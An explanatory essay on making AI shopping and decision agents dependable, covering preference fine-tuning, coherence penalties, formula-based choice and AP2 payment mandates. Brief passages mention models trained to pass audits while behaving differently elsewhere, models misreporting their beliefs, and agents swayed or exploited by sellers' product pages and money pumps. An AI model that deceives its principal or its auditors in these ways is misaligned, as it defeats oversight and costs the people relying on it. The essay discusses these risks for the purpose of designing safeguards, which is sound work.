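Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on decisions that had little to do with the training games. In one test, they asked the agent to imagine riding in a self-driving car with either a family member or a co-worker. The car could kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The researchers asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to buy a car that saves the most lives.

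The self-interested agent's average answer was 20 with a family member aboard and 87.5 with a co-worker. The moral agent's averages were about 66 and 67. Lu and colleagues interpret the first result as self-interest responding to higher stakes, and the second as a Kantian rule that treats everyone alike. But the agent is a passenger in both versions, so its own life is at equal risk, and its utility function contains no term for relatives. A self-interested buyer should also want a car that protects its passengers, but this agent's average for buying one was 0 with family and about 1 with a co-worker. The similarity of the moral agent's two averages isn't much evidence that training had an effect either, since the original GPT-4o averaged 66 and 71.

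The agent was also less predictable than its average answer of 20 suggests. Its 200 answers had a standard deviation of 40.1, the highest possible for that average on this scale, which means that 40 answers were 100 and the other 160 were 0. The average was therefore a poor forecast of any single answer.

The second test was a pricing game that is closer to ordinary business. Two agents sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set prices for 300 rounds. If seller 1 charges $p_1$ and seller 2 charges $p_2$, seller 1 sells

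$$q_1=100\,\frac{e^{8-4p_1}}{e^{8-4p_1}+e^{8-4p_2}+1}.$$

Two sellers charge 1.47 if each maximises its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would. The researchers used one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that pointed out the benefits of undercutting. They ran each combination three times and averaged the prices over the last 20 rounds.

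| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Changing the prompt moved each pair's price by between 0.20 and 0.31, while changing the training with the prompt held fixed moved it by at most 0.20. A principal who paid for the training would therefore still have had to be careful about how the prompt was worded.

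The moral agents charged the lowest prices, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with Kantian preferences. The utility function predicts something else. Its moral term is the profit a seller would make if its rival charged the same price, and this is highest at the monopoly price. Customers' savings don't enter into it. If $s$ is each seller's share of the 100 potential customers, two sellers who maximise the moral function in a single round settle where

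$$4(p-1)(1-s-ws)=1.$$

This gives 1.47 when $w=0$, 1.93 when $w=1$, and about 1.71 at the weight of 0.5 used in training. The moral agents should therefore have charged more than the competitive price, but with one prompt they charged less. They may have learned a general association with fairness instead of the function. Lower prices could benefit shoppers, but a principal who used the function to forecast her agent's prices would have wrongly expected them to be above the competitive price.

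### Writing a risk attitude into the logits

Buchanan and Foster skip the worked examples and train the scores that decide the choice. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and gave it pairs of investment portfolios labelled A and B. Each portfolio had an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent. The principal's utility is return minus a penalty for risk:

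$$V=\mu-\beta R,\qquad R=\mu^2+\sigma^2.$$

A higher $\beta$ means more caution. Suppose A returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. Then $R$ is 289 for A and 1,700 for B. B's utility is 1.86 higher than A's when $\beta=0.0001$, but 4.35 lower when $\beta=0.0045$.

A single-token choice depends on the gap between two logits, so the researchers converted these differences in utility into target gaps. For each pair $m$, the target is

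$$\Delta z_m^*=k\,(\Delta\mu_m-\beta^*\Delta R_m),$$

where $\Delta$ means A minus B, $\beta^*$ is the principal's chosen caution, and $k$ sets how decisive the model should be. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared distance between the model's actual gaps and the targets:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\Delta z_m(\theta)-\Delta z_m^*\right)^2.$$

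The loss lowers A's score relative to B's when it is too high and raises it when it is too low. With $k=1$, a model that matched the targets exactly would pick B in the example about 87 per cent of the time at the lower $\beta$ and about 1 per cent of the time at the higher one. Training made the model much easier to forecast. The untrained Llama had such small gaps between scores that, by Buchanan and Foster's estimates of its scale and risk aversion, it would have picked A only about 60 per cent of the time.

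The researchers trained one model for each value of $\beta$. Training took 0.89 hours for the cautious model and 2.49 hours for the other. They then estimated $\beta$ from the models' choices on held-out pairs.

| Target $\beta$ | Estimated $\beta$ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |

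Both targets fall outside the 95 per cent intervals in the table, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie within them. The intervals are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the discrepancies are too large to be explained by rounding. Their practical claim still holds. In the example above, an error of 0.000013 in $\beta$ changes the difference in utility by about 0.02, and an error of 0.00006 changes it by about 0.08. Neither error would change which portfolio the model favours.

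### Consistency had to be trained separately

Matching the gaps was not enough. In an earlier version, Buchanan and Foster trained mainly on the utility target, and the model learned the right $\beta$ but became more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. They then added penalties for breaking particular rules. The gap should be zero if both labels describe the same portfolio, and it should change sign if the two portfolios swap labels. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio should not change the gap between the first two, whatever order the three appear in. The gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C should equal the gap between A and C.

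| Score (1 is perfect) | Untrained | $\beta=0.0001$: earlier version | $\beta=0.0001$: with penalties | $\beta=0.0045$: earlier version | $\beta=0.0045$: with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a listed label | 0.902 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Treats identical portfolios alike | 0.836 | 0.606 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
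| Prefers higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.355 | 0.948 | 0.587 | 0.800 |

The penalties helped a lot, but the final models didn't beat the untrained one on every measure. The cautious model became less transitive, with cycles in 5 of the 120 sets of three portfolios that could reveal one. Its score on the independence of irrelevant alternatives also fell, from 0.920 to 0.800. The other model's continuity score fell to 0.933, because its preference never switched as it should have on two test paths from a worse portfolio to a better one.

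The fall in independence is less serious than it looks. A score of 0.92 means that the third option changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 1.17, and a score of 0.8 means a factor of 1.5. A model with tiny logit gaps, like the untrained Llama, scores well almost by default because a third option has little to disturb. When Buchanan and Foster trained three models for $\beta=0.0001$ with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 4, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496 as the models became more decisive. A principal who wants an agent that reliably picks the better portfolio may have to accept that irrelevant options will shift its odds more, which matters mainly when two portfolios are nearly tied.

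### Penalising contradictions without choosing the preference

Each of these methods requires someone to write down the principal's utility function, but Andrews proposes a training method that doesn't. A developer would invent choice problems, collect the model's answers without marking any as right, and compute a penalty that is zero exactly when some rational agent could have given all the answers.

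His penalty for probabilities comes from de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books. Suppose the model gives event $i$ a probability $p_i$. An adversary chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, which is negative when he sells the bet to the model, and the stakes can't add up to more than 1 in absolute size. The penalty is the largest profit that he can guarantee himself:

$$L(p)=\max_b\,\min_\omega\,\sum_i b_i\left(1_{E_i}(\omega)-p_i\right).$$

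Here $\omega$ runs over the ways things could turn out, and $1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a fare rising by Friday and 0.6 to it not rising. The adversary sets both stakes at −0.5, which means he sells the agent two bets that each pay 0.50 if they win. Each bet is worth 0.30 at the agent's probabilities, so the agent pays 0.60 for the two. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent gets 0.50 back and loses 0.10 whether or not the fare rises. No other stakes guarantee the adversary a larger profit per unit staked, so the penalty is 0.1.

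The same calculation covers less obvious contradictions. If a model gives rain in Boston a probability of 0.3, but rain in both Boston and New York a probability of 0.4, the adversary can buy a bet on the first and sell a bet on the second for a guaranteed profit of 0.05. Linear programming can check many related events at once.

For purchases, Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 minus the CCEI, so the kitchen agent, which scored 0.8, would get a penalty of 0.2. For choices under uncertainty, he uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that gives the exact conditions under which purchases fit a single set of probabilities and a single risk-averse utility function.

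For example, an outdoor café's agent might buy some claims that pay a dollar if it rains on a certain day and others that pay a dollar if it stays dry.

| | Price of rain claim, dry claim | Agent buys (rain, dry) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 0.60, 0.30 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| Second purchase | 0.30, 0.60 | 20, 40 | 30 |

These purchases pass GARP because the second bundle cost far more than the first budget. But a risk-averse buyer buys more of the pricier claim only if she thinks that outcome is more likely, by at least the ratio of the prices. The first purchase therefore implies that she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies the opposite. If the forecast hasn't changed, no single set of beliefs explains both. To score the contradiction, Andrews shrinks the larger payoff in each comparison until it no longer exceeds the smaller one. A factor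 of 0.5 reduces 4 to 2 and 40 to 20, so the penalty is 0.5.

Andrews proposes these penalties and proves that they have the properties he wants, but he doesn't train a model with them. The closest evidence he cites is from Kim and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models to reduce a related inconsistency in their predictions.

A trained model might also avoid the penalties with a trivial strategy. An agent that always spends the same amount on each option gets a penalty of zero on both kinds of purchase, and its choices fit a valid utility function, whether the options are coffee and tea or insurance and lottery tickets. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to other training. He also suggests putting the same problem to the model in several wordings, which would at least catch agents whose choices depend on phrasing. Buchanan and Foster's results support combining penalties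 with other training, since their model needed a utility target to learn preferences and penalties to keep irrelevant details from affecting them.

### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

An agent with coherent probabilities also has to update them by Bayes' rule when new information arrives. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its principal cares most about sleep or about money. She then books a late flight, which she would do 90 per cent of the time if she cared most about sleep and 30 per cent of the time if she cared most about money. The agent should raise its probability that she cares most about sleep to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent.

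Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found language models to be bad at applying Bayes' rule. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the predictions of a program that follows the rule, the models improved dramatically, including on new tasks. As in Lu and colleagues' method, a formal model produces the answers and the language model learns to imitate them. Qiu and colleagues' training may transfer better because Bayes' rule is the same for flights, suppliers and fares, while a taste for risk or fairness need not carry over from one kind of decision to another.

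### Outside the training problems

Buchanan and Foster's $\beta$ applies to portfolios with a stated return and standard deviation, not to a choice between a refundable hotel room and a cheaper nonrefundable one. Someone could also train a model on hotels and hundreds of other decisions, but each would need its own measurable attributes and formula. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a formula learned for one decision may not carry over to others by itself. Training GPT-4o on a single game changed how it played other games and set prices, but the utility function didn't carry over.

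The single-token format is another serious limit. Buchanan and Foster describe what they install as the preference a model brings *before* it reasons. When they let the untrained Llama explain its reasoning first, its estimated $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, and its bias towards a particular position became about fifteen times as large. They report no such test for the trained models, so the close match between target and estimate is weak evidence about agents that deliberate. An agent that spends several minutes comparing funds before it buys one could keep the installed preference or reason its way past it.

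### Whoever can train it can retrain it

The ease of the method is also a weakness. If about an hour of training can make a model cautious, a similar amount can make it reckless, and a broker paid per trade would have a reason to do that. A company could also change its agent's attitude to risk by accident, for example while training it to be more polite. In the Olmo models described earlier, further training on conversational examples made choices less predictable than they had been after the reasoning stage.

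Buchanan and Foster answer that a preference trained into the model can also be audited. A principal could give the model the same few hundred portfolio pairs after every update and check whether $\beta$ has changed. This is an advantage over a preference that nobody has written down, which provides no number to compare with. But the audit tests only the kind of question it contains, and a dishonest supplier could train a model to pass it and behave differently elsewhere.

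A firm that runs its own copy of an open model can freeze the weights, but most principals use a model on someone else's servers, where the provider decides when the weights change. Even with frozen weights, the agent's behavior still depends on the prompt. In the pricing game, a few sentences of instructions moved prices as much as the training had. The firm can write its own instructions, but a shopping agent also reads product descriptions written by sellers.

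## The view that an explicit calculation should make the choice

A seller's product description can sway even a well-trained model if the model itself makes the choice. Another approach is to have ordinary code make the choice. The language model still reads documents, estimates how likely various outcomes are, and asks the principal how much each outcome matters to her. The code then uses a short formula to combine the numbers and pick an option.

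The philosophy paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that predicting the next word inevitably makes language models' probabilities incoherent and their preferences intransitive, so an adversary can build Dutch books and money pumps against them. This is a reason in principle to distrust the model's own choices, but the contradictions may be small, and Mazeika and colleagues found few preference cycles in the biggest models they tested. The argument also supports only part of the design. Code that gives each option a single number can't rank options in a circle, but the probabilities it uses still come from the language model.

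### Two suppliers and a formula

Suppose a firm's agent has to order a part. Supplier A charges 100 dollars and delivers late 10 per cent of the time. Supplier B charges 88 dollars and delivers late 25 per cent of the time. For each supplier, the formula multiplies the chance of a late delivery by what a late delivery costs the firm, then adds the price.

| | Price | Chance of lateness | Expected cost if lateness costs 100 | Expected cost if lateness costs 60 |
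|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 100 | 10% | 110 | 106 |
| Supplier B | 88 | 25% | 113 | 103 |

A is the better choice if lateness costs 100 dollars, and B is better if it costs 60. To find where the choice switches, set the two expected costs equal, with $L$ for the cost of lateness:

$$100+0.10L=88+0.25L,\qquad L=80.$$

The agent therefore doesn't need an exact figure from the principal. It can ask whether a late delivery would cost her more or less than 80 dollars, which is much easier to answer.

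The choice also depends on the probabilities. If lateness costs 100 dollars and B is late 20 per cent of the time instead of 25, B's expected cost falls to 108 dollars and B becomes the cheaper option. The choice changes at 22 per cent. If the original estimate came from 5 late deliveries out of 20, one fewer late delivery would have changed the choice.

The formula separates beliefs, preferences and choice. The 25 per cent is a belief that someone can check against delivery records, while the 100 dollars is a preference that only the principal can judge. If she dislikes the result, she can see which number to dispute. When a language model just answers "A", she can't tell whether the answer reflects a belief that B is unreliable or a strong preference against lateness.

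### DeLLMa's fruit and shares

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind on GPT-4 and other models that are now obsolete. One of its tasks was to tell a farmer which fruit to plant for the highest revenue, given a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021 and figures on prices and yields.

DeLLMa asks the language model for factors that could affect revenue, and for a few plausible values of each. The model then labels each value on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and code converts the labels into probabilities. The code treats the factors as independent, draws a sample of possible futures, and pairs each future with every fruit. The model ranks these pairs in overlapping batches of 32, according to the farmer's goal.

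Next, the code turns the rankings into utilities with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a close relative of the logit formula, in which the chance that one item ranks above another depends on the gap between their utilities. Finally, it averages over the set $S$ of sampled futures $\theta$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest average:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta\in S}U(\theta,a).$$

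The language model may rank the pairs inconsistently from batch to batch, but the fitted utilities smooth out these inconsistencies, and the last step is plain arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 menus of two to seven fruits, and on 120 similar menus of shares to buy at the start of December 2023 and sell at the end of the month. Its best version picked the most profitable fruit 73.3 per cent of the time and the most profitable share 64.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3 and 35.0 per cent when asked directly. Random guessing would pick the right fruit on about 30 per cent of the menus, so o1-preview was barely better than chance. They found that models asked directly tended to follow the sentiment of the documents instead of working out what would happen if conditions changed. DeLLMa cost between 9 and 37 cents per decision,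 and o1-preview cost 21 cents.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than 240 menus would suggest. All 120 fruit menus use the same seven fruits in the same year, so an agent that knew only which fruit did best would get at least 63 right. The share test also covers only one month.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities contributed. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, a difference of two menus. Both figures come from a version that used fewer samples. Claude 3's accuracy fell more, from 40.8 to 32.5 per cent. For GPT-4, most of the benefit probably came from having to compare fruits in specific imagined futures.

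DeLLMa also guessed the principal's preferences instead of asking. GPT-4's rankings agreed with those of human annotators 70.4 per cent of the time, while the annotators, who were the researchers, agreed with one another 77.5 per cent of the time. That level of agreement is respectable for a goal as simple as revenue, but an agent would have to ask a farmer who also cares about water use or debt.

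### Decisions that come in sequence

An agent that buys parts also has to decide when to reorder, whether to chase a late delivery and when to change supplier. *PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa with a small language model, Mistral-7B, on multi-step block-stacking puzzles in which moves sometimes have random results. DeLLMa beat two standard prompting methods on two-step tasks but got much worse as the number of steps grew. PlanU's own method, designed for planning under uncertainty, stayed accurate on the longer tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had to present each whole plan as a single choice, so DeLLMa couldn't react to what happened along the way.

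*Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives recurring decisions to a *solver*, a program that calculates the best move in each situation from estimated probabilities and costs. An exact solution is optimal for those estimates, but the description of each situation must include everything in the history that matters to the decision. If the solver's records contain only "delivery late", it will treat a supplier who phoned ahead the same as one who could not be reached for a week.

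*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) puts a written utility function in the prompt but leaves the choice to the language model. The model estimates each part of the function and looks for the answer with the highest expected utility. The function makes the objective precise, but the principal can't rerun the choice as code because the search takes place inside the model.

The method also requires that the expected utility can be split into separate estimates that the model can add and multiply. Suppose a buyer values a part by its quality, but only if it arrives on time. The model can multiply the expected quality by the chance of on-time delivery if the two are unrelated for a given supplier. If the supplier's rushed parts arrive on time but are often faulty, multiplying the two estimates will overstate the expected utility.

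### Correcting the numbers first

A formula will still produce an answer from contradictory probabilities, so someone has to check for contradictions before running it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three checks, any of which can reveal a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, an event should never be more likely than a broader one that contains it, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one.

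Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that such contradictions are common. They asked models for probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make at odds set by those probabilities. This profit grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold, which is a serious problem for an agent that gets most of its information from sellers.

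According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* that both schemes work against language models, then tried to remove the contradictions that the schemes exploit by correcting the models' outputs. Unlike Andrews's own training penalties, this correction doesn't change the weights, so a firm could apply it to a model that it rents and can't retrain.

But there are many ways to make a set of probabilities coherent. Suppose the agent gives supplier B a 25 per cent chance of being late and an 85 per cent chance of being on time, which add up to 110 per cent. Subtracting five points from each leaves a 20 per cent chance of lateness, while dividing both by 1.1 leaves about 22.7 per cent. If lateness costs 100 dollars, B's expected cost is 108 dollars after the subtraction and 110.73 after the division. A's is 110, so the agent would choose B after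 the subtraction and A after the division. Either correction protects the firm from a Dutch book without adding any information about supplier B.

### Whether the stated probability is what the model acts on

The design also assumes that a model's stated probability reflects what it has learned about the case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* on four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in small children. They used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For each case, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

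Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 20 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contained information that was missing from its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's decision helped to predict the patient's true condition once they knew the stated probability. If an agent acts on the probability it reports, its decision shouldn't help, whatever its preferences.

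A statistical test found that the decisions contained some information beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers measured how much by training a predictor on the stated probabilities, then adding the decisions and recording how far its error fell. Averaged over the four tasks, the error fell by 15.2 per cent for Llama, 6.2 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1 for DeepSeek and 4.9 for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The intervals for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning include zero. The reduction varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek's decisions added nothing useful on diabetes or crying, but on heart disease they reduced the error by 22.4 per cent.

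This shows a drawback of the explicit calculation. The formula uses only the stated probability, so it discards whatever else the model detected about the case. The loss is usually small with the stronger models, but a firm would need to measure it for its own task.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. Passing both tests means only that some roughly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same choices. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

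An agent that acts on its probabilities may still have probabilities that contradict one another. For example, if supplier B is late 40 per cent of the time in winter and 20 per cent otherwise, and a quarter of its deliveries fall in winter, its overall rate must be 25 per cent. When Yamin and colleagues ran this kind of check on patients' characteristics, the models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this check.

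One objection is that the most capable models hardly need a formula. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) measured how high a probability had to be before a model acted, using several equivalent wordings of the same decision. In weaker models this threshold changed with the wording, but in the strongest the effect largely disappeared. More capable models also behaved more as though they estimated a probability and then applied the rule in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compared models' estimates of their chances of success with the contracts they accepted. Every model's choices could be fitted with a utility function that rose with profit, so they were at least consistent with preferring more money.

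### Separating wrong beliefs from wrong preferences

Wanting more money is a weak requirement, and a principal needs to know whether the model will adopt *her* trade-offs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same four models and four medical tasks to find out. They assumed that a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$ and a deferral costs $c_{\text{defer}}$. If $p$ is the model's stated probability of illness, the expected costs are

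$$\text{diagnose: }(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad \text{rule out: }p\,c_{FN},\qquad \text{defer: }c_{\text{defer}}.$$

If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, for example, diagnosing the illness is better than ruling it out whenever $p$ is above 20 per cent. The researchers used a logit formula to estimate the weight each model's choices gave to each error, then counted how many choices had the lowest expected loss under those weights. They also asked the models which weights they would use.

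| Model | Choices that match the costs the model reported | Choices that match the fitted costs | Match with fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own preferences badly, usually exaggerating how much more heavily they weighted a missed illness than a false alarm. A principal who relied on such an agent's account of how it weighs price against punctuality could be badly misled. The match with the fitted costs is less impressive than it looks, because on some tasks the models almost always deferred, which a deferral cost near zero explains perfectly.

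Yamin and colleagues then put specific costs in the prompt and fitted the models' costs again. The fitted costs usually moved towards those in the prompt, but many fell short or overshot. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so most often.

To separate the effects of beliefs and preferences, the researchers simulated a rational agent with the model's stated probabilities and fitted costs. They replaced its costs with those from the prompt, kept its probabilities the same, and calculated how much its losses should fall. The predicted improvement correlated at 0.56 with the real models' improvement. When they used the costs each model had adopted instead, the correlation rose to 0.91. So most of the gap between the predicted and actual improvement came from models that hadn't fully adopted the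 principal's costs.

To correct the models' beliefs, the researchers put the true probability of illness in the prompt. This should have changed only what the models believed, but it also made them act as though deferring had a higher cost, so they gave more definite diagnoses. Predictions that assumed only the beliefs had changed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.75 when the researchers also allowed the costs to change.

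This is the best evidence for moving the final choice out of the model. Lowering B's chance of lateness from 25 to 20 per cent in the supplier formula leaves the cost of lateness at 100 dollars, but the same correction might also change how much weight a language model gives to lateness. Even GPT-5's 100 per cent is a match with costs fitted to the new choices, and those costs may not be the ones the principal wants.

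### What the formula can't fix

Given the same inputs, the formula always picks the same supplier, so if the firm saves the numbers, an auditor can repeat the calculation months later and see why that supplier was chosen. But if the firm runs the whole process again, the language model may produce a different estimate.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error. If lateness costs 100 dollars and the agent puts B's chance of being late at 20 per cent when it is really 25, the firm orders from B at an expected cost of 113 dollars, when A would have cost 110. But suppose lateness costs 60 dollars, and a misleading product page leads the agent to put that chance at 25 per cent when it is really 60. The firm then orders from B at an expected cost of 124 dollars, when A would have cost 106, even though the audit trail will show no mistake in the arithmetic.

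The other side can also learn to exploit a predictable rule. B wins by 3 dollars if lateness costs 60 dollars. If B works out the formula, it can raise its price to just under 91 dollars and keep the order. *Bellman Language Models* acknowledges that people who deal often with a fixed policy can discover how it decides and exploit it.

The formula is also limited to the options on its list, even when the agent has read each of them correctly. Ordering from B a week early might remove the risk of lateness for 88 dollars, but the formula can't choose that unless someone has thought to list it. In *Bellman Language Models*, the language model still invents new moves. When it keeps handling a situation in a new way that works, that move becomes a candidate for the next version of the solver's list. The language model therefore determines many of the options, even though the designers wanted to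 keep it from making the choice.

Values that nobody wrote down are harder to add. The supplier formula gives no weight to how B treats its workers, or to ten years of good relations with A. It is also risk-neutral, which may be wrong for a small firm that can't survive a large loss. The principal can add a term for each concern she remembers and can put a price on. For a concern she can't price, she can set a hard rule, and the program can delete every option that breaks it. If she rules out suppliers who are late more than 5 per cent of the time, the program deletes both A and B, and the agent has to find another supplier or ask her.

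## The view that the agent's authority should be limited

Some people who want dependable agents argue that a principal doesn't have to predict each choice, or train a model to choose as she would, if she limits how much the agent can spend, where and on what. For example, a rule that removes every option above a certain price keeps the agent from buying anything above that price, even if nobody can predict which of the remaining options it will pick. The agent will sometimes choose badly, and she sets the limits so that she can afford its mistakes.

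Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. If the prompt contains "never spend more than 50 dollars", the model's output still depends on everything else in its input, including sellers' product pages, and it may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. A bank can refuse payments above 50 dollars regardless of what those pages contain.

### What a cap prevents and what it costs

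Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small office, and the bank refuses any single payment above 50 dollars. If the agent makes 200 purchases a month, it can still lose up to 10,000 dollars (200 × 50). A monthly cap of 500 dollars reduces the maximum loss to 500 dollars. But if all 200 purchases are worthwhile and cost 50 dollars each, the cap also blocks 190 of them.

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how likely the agent is to go wrong. Say each purchase leaves the office 10 dollars better off in a normal month, but in a bad month, which has probability $q$, everything the agent buys is worthless. The average gain per purchase is

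$$10(1-q)-50q=10-60q,$$

which is positive if $q$ is below one in six. The number of purchases doesn't appear in the formula. An office that cared only about averages would therefore let the agent make all 200 purchases or none, and a cap of 500 dollars would never be its best choice. The cap makes sense for an office that couldn't survive losing 10,000 dollars, or one where the ten most useful purchases are worth far more than the other 190 (provided the agent makes those ten first).

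A spending cap also limits how much an agent can lose to a money pump. If the cap is 500 dollars, an agent that pays 5 dollars for each swap around a circle of three tickets can make at most 100 swaps. But the cap covers only the agent's payments. If the agent spends 40 dollars on the wrong part and a production line stands idle for a day, the cap does not limit what the idle day costs the firm.

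### Approvals, seller lists and refunds

A principal can also let the agent buy freely up to a set amount per purchase and require it to ask her before spending more. This threshold needs to be combined with a cap on total spending. Otherwise, an agent that has to ask above 50 dollars could make 200 purchases at 49 dollars each and spend 9,800 dollars without asking, perhaps because a seller encouraged it to split its orders. Lowering the threshold instead would take more of her attention, and someone who approves 200 requests a month probably won't read every one.

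A list of allowed sellers keeps money away from fake shops. It doesn't stop the agent from buying a bad printer from an honest shop, and it rules out a new shop with a better price.

Refunds reduce the loss after the agent has made a mistake. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 at the nonrefundable rate and $110 at the refundable rate. The refundable rate costs the principal an extra $10 when the agent picks a suitable room and saves her $100 when it doesn't. It is worth paying for if the agent gets more than one booking in eleven wrong, assuming she notices in time to cancel.

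### How a signed mandate reaches the payment network

A mandate, a recorded statement of what the agent may do, can include several of these limits at once. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds mandates into the payment process. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats an agent that runs on a language model as "a potential attacker" and requires deterministic code to do all the checking. The checks rely on digital signatures, which show who approved a document, and on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the document.

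The sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. If the principal wants the agent to buy them while she is away, the process works like this:

1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates. The checkout mandate names the acceptable sneakers and the shop, and the payment mandate sets a maximum of 200 dollars.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen with no language model behind it, shows her both mandates. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both expire after an hour.
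3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout at 199 dollars.
4. The agent signs two *closed* mandates for this checkout. Each contains the checkout's hash.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details. The provider checks the purchase against her limits, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token.
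6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart matches what she allowed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before it takes the money.

The shop and its processor then return signed receipts. If the principal is present, she skips the open mandates and approves the closed ones herself. A shop that isn't sure it can meet her request can require her to confirm the purchase before it continues. In a later dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve it.

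The first step is the weakest because the agent writes the mandates. If it has misunderstood the request, the mandates will contain the same mistake, and the main safeguard is the principal reading the screen carefully.

### What fits into a mandate

AP2 defines only two kinds of limit on a cart's contents: a list of allowed shops and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The item list is strict. If a mandate allows one pair of shoes in red or blue and one pair of socks, the shop must reject a cart with both a red pair and a blue pair of shoes, or with shoes but no socks. It must also reject a cart with any extras, so a seller can't add an extended warranty.

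Vaguer wishes are harder to include. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The price limit fits directly into a payment mandate, but "close to the main stage" doesn't fit into a checkout mandate. Either the agent has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, or someone has to define a new kind of limit and a way to check it.

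Payment mandates can limit the price of each purchase, the payees, the cards, the dates, how often the agent buys, and the total it spends. The total applies to the whole mandate, so the office with a cap of 500 dollars a month would have to sign a new mandate every month. Someone also has to track earlier payments. If the agent holds two such mandates at once, the office could lose up to 1,000 dollars.

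A spending limit can also fail if different companies' software reads it in different units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single purchase in cents, but one of its examples gives this maximum as 100.50. If a developer enters 500 dollars as 50,000 cents and another company's software reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes 50,000 dollars.

AP2 sends the mandate with the price limit to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor, while the shop gets the checkout mandate. This separation is useful because a shop that knows about a 200-dollar limit has less reason to charge 150. But one company may play several roles, and a shop that processes its own payments could see the limit. It would see it too late to change the price of the current order, but could use it to price the next one.

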